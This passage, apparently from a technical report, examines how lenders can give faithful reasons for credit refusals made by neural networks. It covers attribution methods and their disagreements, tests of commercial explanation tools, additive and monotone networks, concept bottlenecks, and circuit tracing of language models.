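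Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tables of data, one of them about credit approval, and three sets of images. They trained ten networks on each dataset and chose 20 cases to explain. They found the true answers by varying one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recording the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but also failed in many cases. The datasets were small and the experiments did not include boosted trees, so the results may not carry over to a working credit model.

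The principal reasons in a refusal letter can be true despite the theorem. In both example models, utilization accounts for the whole gap between the applicant and someone at 30%. But it would be a mistake to treat that reason as advice and assume that any reduction in utilization would help her.

To advise an applicant, the lender can run the model on the changed values. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs would reveal whether a 5% change in a feature's value can move the output by more than 1%, assuming that the output never changes faster than the inputs. For ten features that may change together, about 20,000 runs detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. By the same formula, a single feature needs only five runs, so a lender can check whether paying down a card would help one applicant with very little computation.

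A newer theorem concerns models that lenders retrain. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows, with a proof checked in the proof-checking language Lean, that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Equally accurate models can use such features differently, like the two networks that relied on late payments and late fees. A ranking that stays the same when the lender switches between such models must misdescribe one of them or leave the two features unranked. Regulation B requires faithfulness to the model that scored the applicant, so the lender has to give up stability or completeness.

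### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each feature's effect was positive or negative. Few compared the numbers, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different quantities.

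The researchers then measured disagreement among six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. They used data on 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven features and labels based on COMPAS risk scores, and a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features. For a neural network trained on the defendant data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in orders that were more opposed than alike. Disagreement was generally stronger on the credit data, perhaps because more features allow more possible orders. It was also at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression.

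Approximation error cannot explain all of this disagreement, because seven features give only 128 combinations and the researchers could calculate exact Shapley values for the defendants. Much of it probably arises because the methods measure different things. In the three-term formula for the woman with the $4,600 balance, a plain gradient gives the coefficients, which are 2.0 for utilization, 0.6 for late payments and −0.01 for each month of account age, so late payments rank second and account age last. Shapley values compare her with a typical approved applicant and put account age second, at 0.70, ahead of the late payment at 0.60. Both rankings are correct, and they differ even though the whole formula is known.

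The experimental results fit this explanation. Plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of a case. Integrated gradients consistently agreed with a method that multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. The two pairs agreed poorly with each other.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks partly for agreement between explanation methods, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree. This may spare a lender some awkward choices between conflicting explanations. But agreement is weak evidence that explanations are faithful, because two methods can share the same fault, as a test on American credit records showed.

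### Commercial tools on American credit records

Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested the software that companies sell to lenders for this purpose. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research center, ran the study with researchers at Stanford, and its funders included JPMorgan Chase and Mastercard's philanthropic arm. Seven companies took part, including Zest AI, H2O.ai and Fiddler. Five supplied reasons for refusals, and the researchers added four open-source tools.

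The data came from a national credit bureau and covered about 650,000 people who applied for a credit card in late 2011 or early 2012. The researchers built four models to predict serious default within two years.

| Model | Features | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 |
| Simple neural network | 44 | 0.802 |
| Complex neural network | 652 | 0.860 |
| XGBoost | 652 | 0.871 |

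The gap between the simple and complex models is large, but it partly reflects the number of features. An automatic procedure picked the 44 features, and nobody refined the models as a lender would.

The companies received the records of 3,000 applicants whose risk of default was above 10% according to XGBoost. For each applicant and model, their tools had to name the four features that contributed most to the refusal. The researchers had no correct answers to check the tools' choices against, so they devised two tests. In one, they looked for other applicants who were similar on the four features and checked whether the model would refuse them too. In the other, they improved the four features and measured how far the predicted risk fell. As a benchmark, they did the same with randomly chosen features and with features closely correlated with the four.

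The tools that used SHAP and chose the features with the largest positive shares passed both tests on simple and complex models. The others, which used LIME or chose the largest SHAP shares regardless of sign, did well on the simple models but poorly on the complex ones, and some did no better than random selection.

Ignoring the sign of a feature's share is an elementary mistake. A feature with a large negative share lowered the applicant's risk, so a letter that ignores the sign could cite her spotless mortgage record as a reason for refusing her. Correcting this takes one line of code, which suggests that some of the failures came more from careless implementation than from limits of the method.

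Tools that did well tended to identify many of the same features. Bad tools also resembled each other but had little overlap with the good ones. A lender that bought two products and found that they agreed therefore could not conclude that either was right.

Even good tools' explanations differed more for the complex models. One tool might list mortgage payments 30 days late and another might list payments 60 days late. Most of these differences disappeared when the researchers counted related features as one. This is encouraging for refusal letters, which usually give broad reasons, and it supports Nair and colleagues' advice to group features before calculating shares.

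The complex models also made individual features less useful as advice. The companies had to suggest changes, ideally no more than four, that would get each applicant approved within a year. For the complex models, the suggested changes were often too few or too small to reverse the refusal. When hundreds of features each have a small effect, changing four of them moves the score very little. Blattner and colleagues warn against treating this as an argument for simple models, since a model with few features may leave out real ways people become creditworthy. Broader groups of related features offered more realistic routes to approval.

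The study could not test the last step, turning features into the wording of a letter, because the credit bureau had withheld some feature names. It also kept each company's results anonymous, so a lender cannot look up which product passed. The tests had no correct answers to compare against, so they could show that a tool was better than chance but not that it had found the principal reasons.

### One explanation, three scores

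Researchers have proposed many ways to score faithfulness directly, and these conflict too. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* compares three common ones:

- Infidelity measures how badly the shares predict what happens to the score when features change. It is the average squared error, so lower is better.
- Sufficiency measures how far the score falls if only the top-ranked features remain. Lower is better here too.
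- Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls without the top-ranked features. Higher is better.

The paper constructs a case in which each measure ranks a different explanation highest. A model has four features and gives a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing them one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three possible attributions, using the top two features for the last two measures.

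| Shares for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The attribution in the top row predicts the effect of each removal perfectly, so its infidelity is zero. But the features interact. With only features 1 and 2 present, the score is 1, so that pair does badly on sufficiency. Features 2 and 3 together give a score of 7, the best of the three pairs. Removing features 3 and 4 leaves a score of 1, so that pair is the best of the three on comprehensiveness, even though removing either feature alone hardly matters.

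Every number in the table is exact, so better measurement would not resolve the conflict between the measures. They conflict because a list of shares could mean that the score would change by these amounts, that these features are enough to produce the score, or that the score depends on them. Developers have to decide which meaning they intend before testing whether it is true, but in practice many do not. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover concluded in 2025 that some of these measures are not reliable enough for real use.

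The law on adverse action notices slightly narrows the choice of test. A notice lists reasons without amounts, so tests that score those amounts, such as infidelity, are a poor fit. The legal setting also supports the paper's preference for a reference near the cutoff but does not settle how to treat factors that matter only in combination. In Circular 2022-03, since withdrawn, the CFPB told lenders to validate the accuracy of their explanation methods but did not specify a test.

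A lender also has to avoid a test that its method cannot fail. The paper shows that Nair and colleagues' procedure for selecting reasons is equivalent to maximizing one measure of faithfulness. That measure is the correlation between how far the score falls and how many of the named factors the lender has replaced with reference values, with Shapley weights on the combinations of factors. A bank that used the procedure and graded its letters by this measure would always get the best possible result. That result would show that the software had calculated correctly, but not that it had chosen the right reasons.

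### What people do with explanations

Faithful reasons are useful only if people can use them, for example to notice a mistake in the model or in a credit file. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same prediction about a defendant. When participants thought the two disagreed, they had to say which they would rely on, and they picked SHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that included it.

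Their reasons had little to do with the case in front of them. In a third of the answers, participants cited the method's theory or how recently it had appeared, and in almost a quarter they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. In another third, they chose the explanation that matched their intuition. This is particularly risky because it favors plausible explanations over faithful ones. If a model has learned something absurd, the faithful explanation will look wrong, and people who choose by intuition will discard the evidence they need to detect the problem. Of the 14 participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, only two said they would use a measure of faithfulness to resolve them.

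Krishna and colleagues also cite experiments on finding errors. Kaur and colleagues found in 2020 that data scientists did not understand popular interpretability tools well and could not use them effectively to debug models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that supposedly interpretable models can make people worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes. A reviewer may therefore miss an error in a scorecard even when every number is visible.

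More recent evidence from lending, such as the 2025 study of AI-assisted loan decisions that compared lists of features with counterfactuals, mostly measures how well people say they understand an explanation. A feeling of understanding could raise trust without improving anyone's judgment. A more informative experiment would give refused applicants letters based on files with deliberate errors, such as a mistyped credit limit, and count how many found the error with each kind of explanation.

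### Failures a lender can prevent

Some of these problems are easy to fix. Calculating Shapley values exactly removes sampling error, so the same applicant gets the same reasons every time the lender runs the software on the same model. Exact calculation becomes practical once the lender has grouped hundreds of features into about ten factors, but it does not make Shapley values agree with the results of other methods.

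Bilodeau and colleagues found that integrated gradients gave noticeably different results depending on whether they set the reference to zero or to each feature's minimum, and they saw no general way to know beforehand which was better. A lender has more guidance because it can use one of the comparisons in Regulation B's commentary. Choosing one in advance and using it for every applicant prevents the lender's reasons from varying with the reference.

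The most useful remedy is to test the specific statement the lender intends to make. If a letter will say that utilization was a principal reason, the lender can replace utilization with the reference value and see how far the risk falls, then compare that with the effect of replacing randomly chosen and closely correlated features, as Blattner and colleagues did. The lender should also change related factors together, because replacing them one at a time can miss a joint effect. The lender can check the software itself on a model whose Shapley values are easy to work out by hand, such as the three-term formula. This would catch a program that confused positive and negative shares, but it would not show that the method works well on a complex model.

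These remedies depend on the lender wanting to give accurate reasons. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model's owner can manipulate the explanations that LIME and SHAP produce. An outside examiner who suspects this needs access to the model and to real applications, because the letters alone could look normal.

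## Networks built so that their reasons can be traced

A lender needs fewer of these tests if it takes its reasons directly from the model that made the decision. Several designs make this possible by limiting what a model can learn. People specify less in these designs than in a scorecard, where they choose every feature and band, but more than in an unconstrained network, where they choose little beyond the inputs.

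Tracing a refusal means linking the score to named quantities, then linking those quantities to entries in the applicant's file. Some designs make both steps readable, while others only add a readable last layer to an ordinary network.

### Additive models

A generalized additive model (GAM) has one term for each feature, and a GA2M adds terms for selected pairs:

log-odds = β₀ + sum of fⱼ(xⱼ) + sum of fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

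The computer learns each function f in a generalized additive model (GAM) from data. A person can read a function of one feature as a curve on a graph and a function of two features as a heat map. A scorecard is a GAM whose curves are step functions.

The versions differ in how they learn the shapes. Explainable boosting machines, Microsoft's software for GA2Ms, build each term from many small decision trees that use only one feature or one pair of features. Neural additive models give each feature its own small network. Each network's whole effect fits on one graph, however complicated the network is, because that feature is its only input.

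In a model without pair terms, a feature's share of the gap between an applicant and a reference is the difference between two points on its curve. Nair and colleagues show how to divide each pair term between its two features so that the results are exact Shapley values. With 20 features and every possible pair, calculating these values takes 760 evaluations per applicant, compared with more than a million for an unrestricted model.

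Pair terms are harder to interpret than they look, because GA2M training fits the best single-feature curves first and uses pairs only for what those curves leave unexplained. In the earlier example, a short credit history and high utilization add 4 to the log-odds of default only when they occur together. If half of all applicants have each problem, independently of the other, the fitted terms would be roughly as follows.

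| Applicant | Constant | History | Utilization | Pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long history, low utilization | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Short history, low utilization | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Long history, high utilization | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Short history, high utilization | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Someone who looked only at the history curve would conclude that a short history always raises risk. The pair term is 1 in both the first and last rows, so it seems to contribute nothing to the gap between them. The effect is visible only when all three terms are added up, which is easy for one pair but tedious for fifty.

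### The pneumonia study

The best-known argument for additive models comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

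The project also tried a less accurate system that learned readable rules. One rule it learned was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used the pattern to decide whom to send home would have put asthmatic patients in danger.

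If the rules contained this pattern, the networks surely did too. The researchers knew several ways to remove it from a network, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what other patterns needed removing. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually aggressive treatment. The researchers chose logistic regression, in which anyone could see the negative weight on asthma and change it.

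Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M on one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. The model had 56 terms, 46 for single features and ten for pairs of features. The second term was for asthma, and its graph showed the same lower risk. The researchers write that an expert can repair the model by deleting this term or redrawing its graph so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one does not shift the general level of the predictions. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests another repair, adding the missing feature that explains the pattern and retraining the model.

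The graphs also revealed problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk, probably because those patients also got care sooner. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk, the old network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too, but nobody knew because the rules did not include it. Another graph had an odd shape because the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, which staff had apparently considered normal and recorded as zero.

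The table gives the AUCs for this dataset and for a second task, predicting which patients would return to the hospital within 30 days.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

On the pneumonia data, the 1990s network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 in AUC, so the GA2M roughly matched the network. Only about 470 patients in the test set died, so chance could explain the smaller gaps. Part of the GA2M's advantage over logistic regression came from its smooth curves. Its AUC fell by about 0.01 when it used the bands that medical experts had drawn for logistic regression.

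These figures describe the models before any correction. Correcting the asthma term would probably lower the measured AUC, because asthmatic patients in the test set had also received intensive care. A developer who judged models only by test accuracy would therefore undo the correction. Deleting one term may also leave part of the pattern in related terms, such as wheezing.

The readmission model shows how readability declines with size. It had 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms. For one patient with a 93% risk, the four largest terms were the number of hospital stays in total and in the past 12, 6 and 3 months. Together they added 1.11 to the patient's log-odds, which were about 4.95 above the average patient's. A letter listing these four terms would have given the same reason four times and accounted for 22% of the difference. Every term was still exact and could be checked against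 the patient's record, so additive models make both steps of the trace readable, although, like long scorecards, they need someone to group the features.

### Monotone networks

Each term in a GA2M combines at most two features, while a monotone network can combine all of its features. However, the monotone network's training fixes the direction in which chosen features may move the score, so more missed payments, for example, can never lower the estimated risk.

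One way to guarantee this is to forbid negative weights. If every weight between a feature and the output is zero or positive, and every unit's output rises with its input, raising the feature cannot lower the output. Developers first reverse any feature that should reduce risk, such as the length of credit history. The earlier two-unit network breaks this rule because it multiplies one unit by −0.5. Nair and colleagues used a more flexible method. It penalizes slopes in the wrong direction during training, checks the result, and raises the penalty until no violations remain.

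They compared their network with an unconstrained one on the simulated credit card data, constraining six of the ten features.

| Network | AUC on training data | AUC on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.810 | 0.787 |
| Monotone | 0.807 | 0.797 |

The unconstrained network fitted the training data better but did worse on new customers, which suggests that it had learned some noise. The test set had only 5,000 customers, so the gap could be partly luck, but the constraint evidently did little harm to the predictions.

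Equifax sells monotone networks under the name NeuroDecision. In a company post, *3 Ways Neural Networks Benefit Consumers*, Yasko (2020) says that the networks' reason codes come directly from the model that produces the score. McBurnett and colleagues explain that Equifax constrains the combined effect of each feature over all its paths through the network. Developers then check the slope for every consumer in the sample, across the feature's whole range. This check is thorough, but it is weaker than a proof for every possible applicant because it covers only the sample.

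On data from 45,000 customers of a European lender, a NeuroDecision model with 30 features had an AUC of about 0.711, and XGBoost with 80 features had 0.712. But the XGBoost model sometimes gave people better scores for having larger loan payments relative to their income, which would be absurd as a reason for a credit decision. The same is true of an effect in a separate test on US subprime auto loans, where an unconstrained network gave consumers higher scores for having more money past due.

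These results come from a company comparing its own product with alternatives, using research models it never put into production. It also left XGBoost unconstrained, although the software supports monotone constraints and many lenders use them. McBurnett and colleagues report that 99.79% of the unconstrained network's reason codes differed in order or content from NeuroDecision's. This does not show that the unconstrained network's codes were wrong, since two models can have different true reasons. Their test of a stand-in model is more informative. They fitted a logistic regression to the same outcome and features as a NeuroDecision network, to see whether it could supply the network's reasons. The regression's list of reasons did not match the network's for 95% of consumers.

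A monotone constraint makes reasons more sensible. If the reference has the best value of every feature, each step from the reference to the applicant can only raise the estimated risk or leave it unchanged, so no feature can receive a Shapley share with the wrong sign. The constraint guarantees only that improving one feature will not worsen the score if nothing else changes. It does not support the claim by McBurnett and colleagues that a consumer who acts on the reasons will always improve their score, because the score may not change and paying off a loan can change several features at once.

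The right direction for a constraint is not always obvious. According to *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026), credit modelers commonly exempt the value zero from the constraint on features such as the number of open loans, because people with no loans have little or no repayment history. A constraint can also rule out a real effect that changes direction, such as the effect of a new account in the two-unit network.

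A monotone network's inputs are as traceable as a scorecard's if their names are equally clear, but some inputs have less clear names. In the European model, one consumer's leading feature was a combination of dwelling type and income, which would be awkward to put in a letter. The constraint fixes the direction of each feature's effect on the score, but the size of the effect still depends on the rest of the record. The lender therefore needs an attribution method and a reference.

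### Concept bottlenecks

The designs so far need named inputs. A concept bottleneck can start from raw data, such as images or transactions. One network, g, turns the raw data into scores for concepts that people have named, and a second model, f, makes the decision from those scores:

concept scores = g(raw data)

decision = f(concept scores)

People have to label the training examples with the concepts as well as the outcomes. A lender might use the concepts "irregular income", "frequent gambling" and "late rent", and add up their scores with a scorecard. If the network mistook a toy shop for a casino, a loan officer could set the gambling score to zero and recalculate the decision. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) calls such a correction an intervention.

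The main weakness is leakage, where a concept score carries information that its name does not cover. Suppose the gambling score is 0.95 for gamblers who also take cash advances and 0.90 for other gamblers. Both scores correctly indicate gambling. But if the scorecard multiplies the score by 4, cash advances add 0.2 to the log-odds, and the letter would list that increase under gambling. Training the two parts together encourages leakage, because the first network learns to pass on any information that helps the second part predict.

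Formally, a concept leaks if its predicted score contains more information about the outcome than its true value does. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by accuracy instead. If a model is more accurate than the best possible predictor using only the true concepts, it must be using other information.

Good accuracy does not prove that the concepts mean anything. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) considers a network that describes each image with d numbers, where weighted sums of those numbers can separate the classes. A bottleneck of random, meaningless concepts can then also separate the classes, provided it has on the order of d concepts. The paper proposes a tree of small bottlenecks, in which each prediction uses only the concepts along its own path. With m branching points, it would take about m times as many random concepts to separate the classes.

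Other remedies restrict the scores themselves. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes "hard" bottlenecks, which round each score to yes or no before the decision. In the gambling example, this would remove the difference between 0.90 and 0.95. According to the paper, designs that represent each concept with many numbers to recover accuracy also tend to leak more.

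One recent test for leakage is to shuffle the concept labels among the training examples and retrain the model. The labels then carry no information, so a model that really decides through its concepts should do no better than guessing. The model in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) showed no sign of leakage in this test or in a second one. Both tests used small photographs with complete concept labels, and a lender with raw transactions would rarely have such labels.

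A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found outcome leakage scores of 0.052 for the standard bottleneck, 0.098 and 0.108 for two richer ones, and 0.002 for the fourth. The fourth scored lowest because it predicts the answer from the image and bypasses its concepts, so its concept scores are not the reasons for its decisions.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign. Concept lists are usually incomplete, and a model that must identify reptiles without a concept for scales will be inaccurate unless it gets that information some other way. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes allowing the leakage but training the model to stay accurate when people correct all the concepts. This is a reasonable goal for a radiologist who wants better predictions, but it suits lending less well, because the leaked information could be a principal reason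 for a decision and have no name. A lender could instead put the unnamed information in a separate term, so that it would at least know how much of each score it could not explain.

Even without leakage, only the last step is readable. An ordinary network produces the "irregular income" score, and Espinosa Zarlenga cites evidence that a network can predict a concept accurately while relying on unrelated parts of the input. The applicant can dispute whether her income is irregular, but the lender may be unable to show which deposits led to the score. If the lender can define irregular income with a formula, it should use the formula instead, which avoids the problem. The network is more useful for concepts that have no formula, such as whether the text of a transaction refers to a casino.

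### Readable summaries of monthly histories

Another design lets a network learn how to summarize a history but fixes the form of the summary in advance. Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, uses two main kinds of summary, a fading total e and a peak m, which the model updates each month:

e = α × last month's e + g₁(this month's value)

m = the larger of last month's m and g₂(this month's value)

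Training determines the curves g₁ and g₂, which can only rise, and α, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how quickly the influence of older months fades. Suppose α is 0.5, the curves leave values unchanged, and a borrower's utilization over four months was 20%, 90%, 50% and 30%.

| Month | Utilization | Weight | Contribution to the fading total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
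| 2 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.300 |
| Total | | | 0.800 |

The peak is 0.90, from month 2. Both summaries can be traced to particular statements, so a borrower could find the mistake if the limit on the second statement was wrong. The trace is as complete as for a hand-engineered feature, even though nobody chose the rate of fading.

The accuracy gain is small and depends on what else the model may use. Tan tested the method on American Express data covering 458,913 customers with up to 13 monthly statements each. The best unrestricted model scored 0.783 on the accuracy measure. Limiting the model to 15 summary scores lowered the score by about 0.09, and adding three learned features recovered only 0.004 to 0.005, about a twentieth of the loss. Learned features did not significantly improve an unrestricted model with 188 ordinary features. However,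 the unrestricted model's output moved in the wrong direction in 9% to 15% of tests that raised a single feature.

The features that helped most consistently were not the most readable. A small network mixed 15 monthly series, such as measures of delinquency and risk, and the model then took the mixture's highest value, its lowest value and a total that gave older months less weight. The directions of effect were still guaranteed, but the mixture has no name. Separate summaries of each series would be easy to name, but they made predictions worse for customers with short histories.

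Tan had more success with separate series on mortgages, training on loans issued through 2005 and testing on loans from 2007 to 2009. In the model, unemployment and house prices could change how quickly each history lost influence and how much each month counted. This raised AUC by 0.015 to 0.021 on loans from Fannie Mae and by 0.006 to 0.013 on those from Freddie Mac, the two large US mortgage companies. Each resulting score belonged to one series, such as the depth of delinquency, but combined 21 internal summaries. A lender could name the series in a letter, though tracing its score to particular months would take more work. The national unemployment rate could change how much an old missed payment counted against two borrowers in the same month, but it could not explain why one was riskier than the other.

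Tan's rule that a higher balance or a later payment must never lower the risk also excludes some familiar features, such as the trend in a balance. A falling balance usually suggests lower risk, but a higher balance in an early month makes the fall steeper and so could lower the risk, which the rule forbids. Tan notes that companies have patented and deployed other monotone networks that take histories as input. Sudjianto and Burakov cite a September 2026 working manuscript by Sudjianto that also uses interpretable temporal features, in this case to give adverse action reasons for neural credit models with monthly histories.

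### Features that a machine proposes

Without such restrictions, learned summaries no longer correspond to named features. *From Rules to Representation* (2026), by the digital lender Branch, describes how the company replaced more than 700 hand-engineered features of customers' event histories with 64 learned numbers. Its staff no longer had to maintain hundreds of rules, but none of the 64 numbers corresponds to one of the old features.

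Using a language model does not by itself make the reasons for a credit score traceable. *LendNova* (2026) turns credit records into short written "credit stories". A language model converts each story into a list of numbers, and another model predicts the risk from those numbers. The stories are readable, but the features that determine the score are as hard to name as those of an ordinary deep network.

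A lender could keep the names by using the language model only during development. The model would read sample histories and propose definitions, such as "number of cash advances in the week before payday, over the past six months". An analyst would approve, change or reject each one, and ordinary code would then calculate the approved features for every applicant. The language model would never process an application, so its opacity would not affect the trace. The lender could follow a refusal back through a fixed formula to particular cash advances.

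The analyst would have to approve the code as well as the wording. If the code counted every cash withdrawal as a cash advance, the letter would give a clear and plausible reason that was false. The analyst would also have to check for proxies, as on a scorecard. A machine that proposes hundreds of features a day could easily overwhelm the analyst, so the lender would do better to send only those that noticeably improve predictions on held-out data.

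## Reading a network's internals or asking it for its reasons

A lender may already have a network that nobody designed to be traceable, or it may want a language model to assess applications. Researchers can translate some of the internal activity of such networks into terms people recognize. A language model can also write a reason for its own decision. Either account could go into a refusal letter if it described what actually produced the refusal.

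### Sparse autoencoders

A network's activations are the numbers its units produce for a particular input. Single units are hard to name, perhaps because of superposition, so researchers train a second network to express the activations in a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. In a common version of this second network, called a sparse autoencoder, the calculation is

a = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

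x̂ = W₂a + b₂

Here x is the list of activations at one layer, a is the longer list, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from a. The entries of a are sparse features. Training chooses the weights W and constants b to minimize

sum of (x − x̂)² + λ × sum of a

The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding the activations, and the second penalizes using many sparse features at once, so the best solution can leave some error in order to use fewer features. Suppose one solution rebuilds x perfectly with feature values that add up to 3.0, while a simpler one leaves a squared error of 0.2 with values that add up to 1.8. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 0.30 and 0.38, so the perfect solution has the lower total. If λ is 0.3, the totals are 0.90 and 0.74, so the simpler one does.

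People then name each sparse feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. In an early success described in Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, researchers decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Some responded to DNA sequences, others to legal language or Hebrew text. A rater who did not know which were which found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons.

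These names are still guesses. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how language models add two-digit numbers, where they could check each feature against every possible input. They had made many mistakes when they relied on example texts alone. One feature seemed to mean "the sum ends in 5" but meant "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". A validator naming features in a credit network could seldom check them so completely, and might label a feature "gambling" when it responds to any card payment after midnight.

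Sparse features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that a model completed with the word "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. A credit network might have dozens of features for different kinds of late payment, and someone would have to group those features before ranking the reasons.

### Circuit tracing

A list of active features does not show which of them caused the output. Circuit tracing tries to connect them, from the input through the intermediate steps to the answer. Ameisen and colleagues proceed as follows:

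1. They train a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the blocks of neurons in a language model. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, the largest version had 30 million features. About 235 were active for each word or word fragment.
2. They substitute the transcoder for those blocks. For one prompt at a time, they add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, so that the output matches the original model's exactly. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier word, at their original values.
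3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one by multiplying its activation by the weight between them. With attention fixed, the contributions to a feature add up exactly to its total input, much as points add up on a scorecard.
4. They draw the contributions as a graph, remove the least influential parts and group similar features by hand. Before grouping, a graph often still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections.
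5. They suppress some features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the graph describes a substitute, which may arrive at the same output in a different way.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to a medical question. The researchers described a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe abdominal pain, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which one other symptom a doctor should check for, and it answered "visual disturbances".

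In the graph, features for her pregnancy and symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that did not appear in the prompt. Pregnancy contributed most, followed by blood pressure. The preeclampsia features then activated features for its other symptoms, including vision problems. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a symptom of the gallbladder and bile duct disorders that also appeared in the graph.

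This is close to what a lender needs, since it links facts in a file to a named intermediate judgment and then to an outcome. But the symptoms came from a textbook. In another case, a man had fatigue and swollen ankles, and the model recommended asking about chest pain. Features for a heart emergency contributed to that answer, but the graph linked them only weakly to any symptom he had reported. A lender with a graph like that would know the model had rated an applicant as risky but not why.

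### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues found that tracing gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A lender that could explain a quarter of its refusals this way would still have to give reasons to the other applicants it refused.

One cause is the part of the activations that the transcoder fails to rebuild. Ameisen and colleagues measured a normalized error of 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 11.5% for a smaller research model with 18 layers. These figures don't measure the share of reasons that are missing, because the lost part could be irrelevant to one decision and decisive in another. It appears in the graph as "error nodes", which influence later features but have no name and no traceable origin. When someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled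 spelling, nearly everything in the graph for the scrambled words was error. Unusual credit files could cause the same problem, and their refusals are the ones that most need explaining.

Fixing the attention patterns hides other causes. Given a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the model correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature marking B as correct but did not show how the model had identified it as correct. In lending, an equivalent graph would trace a refusal to a feature marking the account as bad, without showing what was bad about it.

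The graphs also show only active features, but a decision can depend on a feature that something else has switched off. Ameisen and colleagues found such features by comparing two similar prompts, one about a famous athlete and one about an unknown name. A lender already needs this kind of comparison to explain a refusal.

Credit files can be long, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* acknowledges that the method must improve before it can handle reasoning thousands of words long. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for tracing models whose weights are public, which makes access less of an obstacle, but a lender that rents a closed model over the internet still cannot inspect the model's activations.

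Some researchers think it is unnecessary to interpret a network through a substitute. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata attributes the tangled neurons of one well-known image network mostly to its architecture and to weak tools. After ordinary design improvements, at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. If it holds for credit networks, a validator could avoid the error that a transcoder adds, but would still have to work out how thousands of interpretable neurons produced one refusal.

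### From full explanation to translation

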